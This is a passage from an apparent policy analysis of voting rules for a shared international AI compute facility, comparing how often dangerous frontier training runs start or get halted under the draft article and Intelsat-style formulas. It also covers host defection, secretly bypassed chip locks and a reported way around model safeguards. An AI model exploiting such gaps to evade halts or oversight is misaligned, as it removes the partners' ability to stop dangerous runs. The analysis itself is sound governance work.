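Suppose each of the other eight partners has a 70% chance of objecting to a dangerous run after seeing the tests. The 1964 formula would then stop the run 18% of the time, and either the 1971 rule or one vote per state would stop it 55% of the time. Under the draft rule, two partners can pause the run, which would happen almost always, and four can keep it stopped, which would happen 94% of the time.

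The table below combines this with the approval vote. It shows how often a dangerous run proposed by A starts and avoids a lasting halt, and how often the partners refuse A a safe run. It assumes that the panel makes the same errors as a partner and that nobody votes in bad faith.

| Rule | Dangerous run starts and continues | Safe run refused |
|---|---|---|
| Draft article | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Intelsat 1964 | 64% | 0.01% |
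| Intelsat 1971 | 19% | 0.2% |
| One state, one vote | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| Unanimity | 0.07% | 57% |
| Vetoes for A and B | 11.6% | 10.2% |

Only unanimity lets through fewer dangerous runs than the draft rule, but it refuses more than half of the safe ones. The two vetoes refuse about as many safe runs as the draft rule and let through almost thirty times as many dangerous ones. The exact figures again assume that partners judge independently, but the large gaps come mostly from whether the owner can block a halt, which doesn't depend on the error rates.

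The table omits the cost of pausing safe runs under the draft rule. If each of the eight independently objects to one safe run in ten, two or more will object to 19% of safe runs, triggering a pause. Each pause wastes up to $0.5 billion, so the average loss is up to about $90 million per safe run.

The speed of a decision matters as well as the votes it needs. The 1971 Intelsat board had to meet at least four times a year, according to the treaty text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency. A facility that can complete 10²⁷ FLOP in three months could start and finish a run between two such meetings, so Clause 2 operates by notice to the panel, without a meeting.

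People may also fail to use a power to stop something. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and became trapped, and Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Partners may likewise assume that somebody better informed will act. The panel should therefore have both the power and the duty to call a halt when its own tests find a listed ability.

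Someone must also be able to carry out the stop. Perez had two language models sort some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked the technical ability to stop agentic systems, while for informational and economic harms they mostly lacked the legal authority. The percentages are rough because they depend on the models' judgement. Still, the one-hour deadline in clause 2 is of little use unless the operator rehearses the stop.

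### When approvals expire in a crisis

In the fifth case, only A and the four smallest partners attend, with 56 votes between them. The 1964 formula lets them renew every approval, but it also lets them approve new runs, so the boycott gives A control of the facility. Under the 1971 rule, five governors with 56% of the votes are not a quorum.

Intelsat avoided this problem differently. Its 1964 agreement, as printed by the UK Foreign Office, stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, so members could disagree for years without interrupting satellite service. That is a good default for telephone calls but a bad one for a frontier run that half of the partners have stopped monitoring.

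Under the draft rule, the frontier run stops while the hospital software and small experiments continue. If the frontier run was using half of the chips, the boycott costs the partners $500 million a month instead of $1 billion. A loses $200 million of this and the four absent partners together lose $220 million, so both sides have some reason to come back.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a worse version of this crisis. A state that had secretly bypassed the locks on its own chips could refuse to renew authorisation for everyone else's, so its own would keep running while theirs stopped. The draft limits that advantage because the refusal would shut down only frontier work in the facility, but it does not address the bypassed chips.

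Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to stop a partner from quietly keeping some machines on an old approval. The device holding each approver's signing key could add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signs, and refuse to sign two approvals that conflict. They leave the details to further research.

### Where the draft fails

The article works quite badly when only one partner can see a danger. Suppose B knows from its own laboratory that A's run is dangerous, and the other seven voting partners each object only 10% of the time, as they would to a safe run. B finds a second objector 52% of the time, largely by luck. It finds the three other objectors it needs for a lasting halt 2.6% of the time. B then has two weeks to persuade the others.

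The one-partner hold would stop the run for 72 hours while B makes its case, but access to the model would help more. Scher and colleagues let their technical body demand a copy of the partly trained model at any time. If the panel had this right, B could tell it which test to run without revealing the source of its suspicion, and the result would convince the others more than B's word would. This fails if nobody can design a test for the danger, or if B doesn't trust the panel with the secret.

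The second problem is that four partners that always vote together can refuse every new run and keep any halted run stopped. E, F, G and H could do this, but they could not block anything under either Intelsat formula.

One fix is a second vote. If four partners have blocked a run that the panel cleared, a fresh group of experts could answer their written objections and assess the run again. If this group also clears it, five votes would be enough to approve it. E, F, G and H could then delay the run but couldn't stop it unless a fifth partner joined them. If the error rates stay the same and the second group judges independently, the share of A's dangerous runs that start rises from 6.9% to 10.7%. That's a substantial increase, so partners that don't expect a bloc shouldn't adopt the second vote.

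The third failure is the host ignoring the vote, which no voting rule can fix. If A keeps its run going through a 14-day halt, it gains about 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times the compute used to train GPT-4. Forethought's plan would put half of the project's computing outside the United States, which would halve that gain. The split key to the weights wouldn't help much, because the chips must be able to read the weights during training.

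A host can also break the arrangement by stopping something that its partners want. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after it trained a filter against that method.

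If A did the same to a model trained in the shared facility, its order would cut off eight partners that had paid for 60% of the machines. The draft lets them stop a workload under clause 2 but gives them no way to keep one running, so they would have no remedy. They could ask for a second copy of every approved model to run on another partner's territory, but that would add another place from which the weights could be stolen.

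### Which clause to change

The panel causes nearly all refusals of safe runs, because the draft allows no appeal of the panel's errors. Lowering the number of votes in clause 1 to avoid paralysis would therefore be a mistake. The table uses the same error rates as before and assumes that A proposes the run.

| Version of clause 1 | Dangerous runs that start | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Panel clears and six partners agree (the draft) | 6.9% | 10.5% |
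| Panel clears and five partners agree | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| The draft, but seven partners may overrule the panel's refusal | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Panel clears and seven partners agree | 2.0% | 13.4% |

Letting seven partners overrule the panel removes more than nine tenths of the refusals and raises the danger by three percentage points. Requiring five votes instead of six raises the danger by nine points and removes almost no refusals. The override weakens the draft rule in the first case, where A's run would now start 5% of the time despite the panel's warning. A could also buy the votes to overrule the panel, but six partners would have to sell, at a cost of at least $14.4 billion.

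The same reader could require three partners instead of two for a 14-day halt. That cuts needless halts from 19% to 4% of safe runs and still halts 99% of dangerous ones. I think this is the improvement with the smallest downside for anyone who expects a partner to abuse the power, although it makes it harder for a lone state that has seen a real danger to get a halt.

Someone who fears a dangerous run more than an idle facility should change clause 1 to require seven votes. The share of dangerous runs allowed to start would then fall from 6.9% to 2.0%. But any three partners could block a run, so there would be more holdouts and more refusals.

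They should also look at clause 3. If three partners instead of four could keep a run stopped, lasting halts would catch 99% of dangerous runs instead of 94%, but also 3.8% of safe runs instead of 0.5%. A lone partner with secret evidence would then have to convince only two others instead of three.

Clause 5 can also be made stricter or looser. For a cautious reader, the size limit for routine work should shrink by 24% for every 90 days without a renewal, to keep pace with better algorithms. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would then fall to about 5.8×10²⁴ after a six-month crisis. A reader who fears paralysis could let a frontier run continue for 30 days after its approval expires, if the panel agrees and fewer than two partners object. A run using the whole facility would do about a third of its work in those 30 days, so the panel would need to keep testing the model while the diplomats were not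 meeting.
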